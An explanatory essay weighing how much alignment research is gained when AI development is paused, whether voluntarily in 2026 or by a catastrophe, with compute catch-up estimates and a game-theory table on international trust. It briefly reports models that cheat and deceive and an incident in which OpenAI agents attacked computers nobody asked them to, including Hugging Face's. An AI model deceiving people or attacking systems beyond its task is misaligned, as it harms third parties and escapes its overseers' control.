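AI companies slowed down voluntarily in 2026, by weeks rather than years. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

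In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continued while the training run was on hold, so most of that time was not lost. By the same logic, a catastrophe that stopped large training runs but let researchers keep working would delay AI by much less time than the stoppage lasted.

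Rules that apply repeatedly can have a larger effect. Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to develop others. Lifland estimates that applying this wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are very uncertain.

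Anthropic's reassignment of staff may matter more than the delay itself. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety work, including alignment. Even if they stayed for only six weeks, they would do about 12 person-years of work. Some critics want much more. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls the safety practices that Anthropic holds up as an example to others "woefully inadequate".

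A company that chooses to pause can keep its alignment researchers working and add more, so $D_A$ can be negative. If capabilities research stops for half a year while alignment research runs at 1.2 times its normal rate, the gain is 0.6 years, slightly more than the length of the pause. In the catastrophe example, five years of delay produced a gain of two years. A planned pause that kept alignment research at its normal rate could match that in two years.

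People can cheat on a planned pause. Carlsmith calculates that if the leading developers stopped and algorithms elsewhere kept improving at their usual pace, a group with a tenth as much compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A war that destroyed most of the world's chips would hold back AI development without inspectors, at least at first. But a country left with a tenth of the old compute might regain the old frontier almost as quickly as the group with a tenth in Carlsmith's example.

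### Would researchers have anything useful to study?

In 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Some opponents replied that a pause would make alignment research worse. They argued that researchers learn by trial and error on models, and that a pause would leave them with models too weak to show the problems that matter. They pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when the field had little to experiment on and produced mostly theory, much of which proved of little use.

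Amodei agrees that slowing down made little sense in 2023. He compares studying alignment on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks the objection no longer holds, because the models of 2026 can act on their own, and some cheat and deceive. He calls them an "almost endless gold mine" for research.

That reply is good for a pause of a few years, but it weakens as the models available during the pause fall further behind the ones that will eventually be dangerous. Suppose a safety method has a 25% chance of failing each time developers move to a new generation of models. After three generations, it has a 42% chance of still working. If the catastrophe strikes three generations before the dangerous system, two extra years of safety work are worth only about as much as ten months of work done just before that system arrives. Extra time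 is most useful when the dangerous system is close, but that is also when a catastrophe would delay it the least.

Opponents of a pause also warned that AI might leap forward when the pause ended. If training stopped for a decade while chip performance per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, developers could then buy sixteen times as much computing power for the same money and suddenly train much larger models. Alignment researchers would then have less time to learn from each generation of models before the next appeared.

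The danger is smaller if the catastrophe stops chipmaking than if a financial crisis or pandemic halts training but leaves the chip factories running. If capabilities research ran at twice its normal rate for two years after recovering, $D_C$ would fall from five years to three, and the two-year gain would disappear. The lost time would also come from the last years before the dangerous system, when researchers can learn the most from the available models.

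### Trust and caution after a disaster

Progress on alignment would help little if a catastrophe made governments too frightened of each other to use it. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with hypothetical odds for two countries that could each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. With these odds, each country may want to go slowly if it expects the other to do the same, and to rush if it doesn't.

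With two more assumptions, it is possible to work out how much trust going slowly requires. Suppose each country is equally likely to win if both rush, and values a future led by its rival half as much as one it leads itself. Count extinction as 0, a future your country leads as 1 and a shared future as 0.75. The average results for your country are:

| | The other country goes slowly | The other country rushes |
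|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.35 |

If $p$ is the probability that the other country goes slowly, you should do so too when

$$0.675\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) > 0.5\,p + 0.35\,(1-p)$$

This is true when $p$ is above about 46%. Suppose a war lowers each side's estimate from 60% to 30%. Both sides then rush, and the chance of extinction rises from 10% to about 55%. To make up for that increase, two extra normal years of alignment work would have to lower the risk by more than 22 percentage points a year.

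Disasters can also make governments more cautious. In 1925, less than seven years after a war in which armies had used poison gas on a huge scale, governments signed the Geneva Protocol against the use of chemical and biological weapons. Fear of these weapons had produced a treaty while Allied scientists were still boycotting their German colleagues. Governments might similarly agree to restrict AI if it had visibly caused the catastrophe. If the cause was a virus or a territorial dispute, they would have less reason to blame AI and more reason to want it.

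People can also become cautious without a catastrophe. An incident involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, was one of two things that persuaded Amodei to call for slower progress. A swarm of these agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

A possible alignment gain is no reason to want a catastrophe. A war or pandemic large enough to delay AI by years could kill millions of people, and in the examples here, its effect on alignment research ranges from a gain of a few years to a loss of two years. Governments and companies can get the same extra research by hiring more alignment researchers, or by deliberately slowing AI development while their current alignment researchers keep working.
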